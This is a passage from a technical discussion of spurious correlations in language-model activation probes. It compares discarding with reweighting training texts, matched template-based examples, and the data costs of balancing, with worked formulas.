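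Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that a classifier has stopped using the misleading feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes a classifier for images of skin lesions, some of which show a patch. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell significantly. The same pattern would appear if the classifier had become more likely to call any lesion without a patch malignant.

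### Discarding texts or weighting them

For a difference-in-means probe, capping and equal weighting have the same effect on source shares if the cap makes all the datasets equal in size. For logistic regression, their effects can differ greatly.

When a linear boundary separates the training texts perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty moves towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest text on either side. Giving a text more weight doesn't change that boundary. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) review evidence that weighting therefore fails when the classes are separable and there are more dimensions than texts, but that discarding texts from the larger class can still help.

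Discarding texts works by removing some of those nearest the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows that the effect depends on how often extreme examples occur. The largest of 2,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for 100 draws. A large dataset therefore extends farther towards the boundary and pushes it away, and cutting that dataset to 100 texts restores the symmetry. If texts are spread evenly up to a fixed limit, both samples reach almost to that limit and discarding data makes no difference.

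An idealised case connects this result to the effective number of sources. If texts within a source don't vary, and the offsets have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another and to c, the maximum-margin direction is the difference in means with every source weighted equally. Dataset size then has no effect, so neither caps nor weights can improve the direction, but adding sources can.

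With more texts than dimensions, weighting can be the better choice. Stromberg and colleagues derived the weight on the rarer class that minimises the error of the worse-classified class. Their model assumes normally distributed activations and a squared-error loss. For a rare class with share π and a ratio δ of dimensions to texts, the best weight is

(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ), provided that δ < 2π.

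If the rare class makes up 20% of the texts and there are five texts per dimension, the best weight is 7, higher than the usual 4. At that weight, weighting gave a lower error than discarding texts because it used all the data.

On Llama-3.1-8B, RepBench's mathematics probe has fewer training texts than dimensions, so weighting the texts differently may have little effect. It could still have some effect because Li and colleagues penalize large probe coefficients. David and colleagues' probe has about 33 training texts per dimension, so weighting its sources equally would be a reasonable alternative to stricter caps.

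### Matched examples from shared templates

In matched examples, both labels come from one source and the individual texts are also similar. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. These are concepts a text expresses, not capabilities it requires, but the method could apply to both.

The researchers used 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg's free e-books as templates. For each template, one instance of GPT-4o wrote a text that expressed the concept and another wrote a text that did not, both imitating the template's sentence structure. For example, a line in which Miss Anstice says she wants the girls to understand something became "I aim to reach a million followers this year" for ambition and "I need the followers to see this" for its absence. GPT-4o then labelled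 all the texts again, and the researchers kept only the pairs that received opposite labels. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

Each template that survives the filter has one text with each label, so the template can't predict the label, although vocabulary still can. On Llama-3-8B, a last-token probe for ambition reached 92% accuracy at the final layer, but Abdelwahab and colleagues reached 87% by averaging the token vectors that enter the model's first layer. That average ignores word order, so it works much like a text-only baseline. Words such as "aim" and "reach" are fair evidence of ambition, but the result shows that matching sentence structure leaves large differences in wording.

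Generating the texts with two instances of GPT-4o creates another risk. The instances had different instructions, so any habit that only one set of instructions encouraged would appear with only one label. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that the test texts come from the same process and that subtle patterns may still reveal the label. They also applied the probes to 50 longer stories per concept, where the average score rose in sentences that expressed the concept and fell elsewhere. A language model wrote those stories too, so this result doesn't rule out that the probes learned a difference in style.

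Having several models each write texts with both labels would prevent a probe from succeeding merely by identifying the model, but it wouldn't remove habits the models share when given the same instructions. As with rewritten texts, testing on pairs written by people would be a better check for those habits.

### What the measures cost

Balancing can require discarding most of the data. The four groups in Waterbirds have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images, so reducing each to 56 leaves 224 of 4,795. Caps are usually less drastic, but they limit useful negatives as well as useless ones. If a mathematics probe's pool includes four physics datasets, a cap of 30 texts per dataset allows only 120 physics texts among 5,400 negatives, even though physics texts may be the best for teaching the probe to distinguish mathematics from other technical material.

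Choosing closer negatives raises a different problem, because they are more likely to need the capability. Suppose a fraction f of the negatives actually call for mathematics. Their average activation then includes f·c, and the difference-in-means direction becomes

(1 − f)c + (ō⁺ − ō⁻).

The mislabelled texts shrink the capability part and leave the source part as large as before. They also lower a perfect detector's AUC to 1 − f/2, where f is the fraction of test negatives that need mathematics. If f is 40%, the AUC is 0.80. Someone would therefore have to read the close negatives before using them.

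Matching also narrows the range of texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues removed templates that weren't about people, and all their texts are short. For mathematics, a non-mathematical question about workers painting houses is easy to write, but a natural non-mathematical version of an algebraic proof is much harder. Selecting only existing datasets with both labels narrows the range too. Taking equal numbers of malicious and harmless texts from each of David and colleagues' mixed datasets would leave about 22,000 of their 168,440 texts and exclude the Enron emails, the writing prompts and the programming exercises entirely.

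A compromise is to combine crossed examples with a broad, capped pool. If a share q of each class comes from sources that contribute equally to both classes, and the rest comes from single-label sources, the expected squared size of the unwanted part becomes

r² (1 − q)² (1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻).

When half of each class comes from crossed sources, as in Choo and colleagues' training data, the total is a quarter of its nested value. In the example with two positive benchmarks and a capped negative pool, it would fall from 0.55 to 0.14, while increasing the positive benchmarks to six would lower it to 0.22. The calculation assumes that the crossed sources look the same under both labels, which may not be true even if a single model writes all of them.
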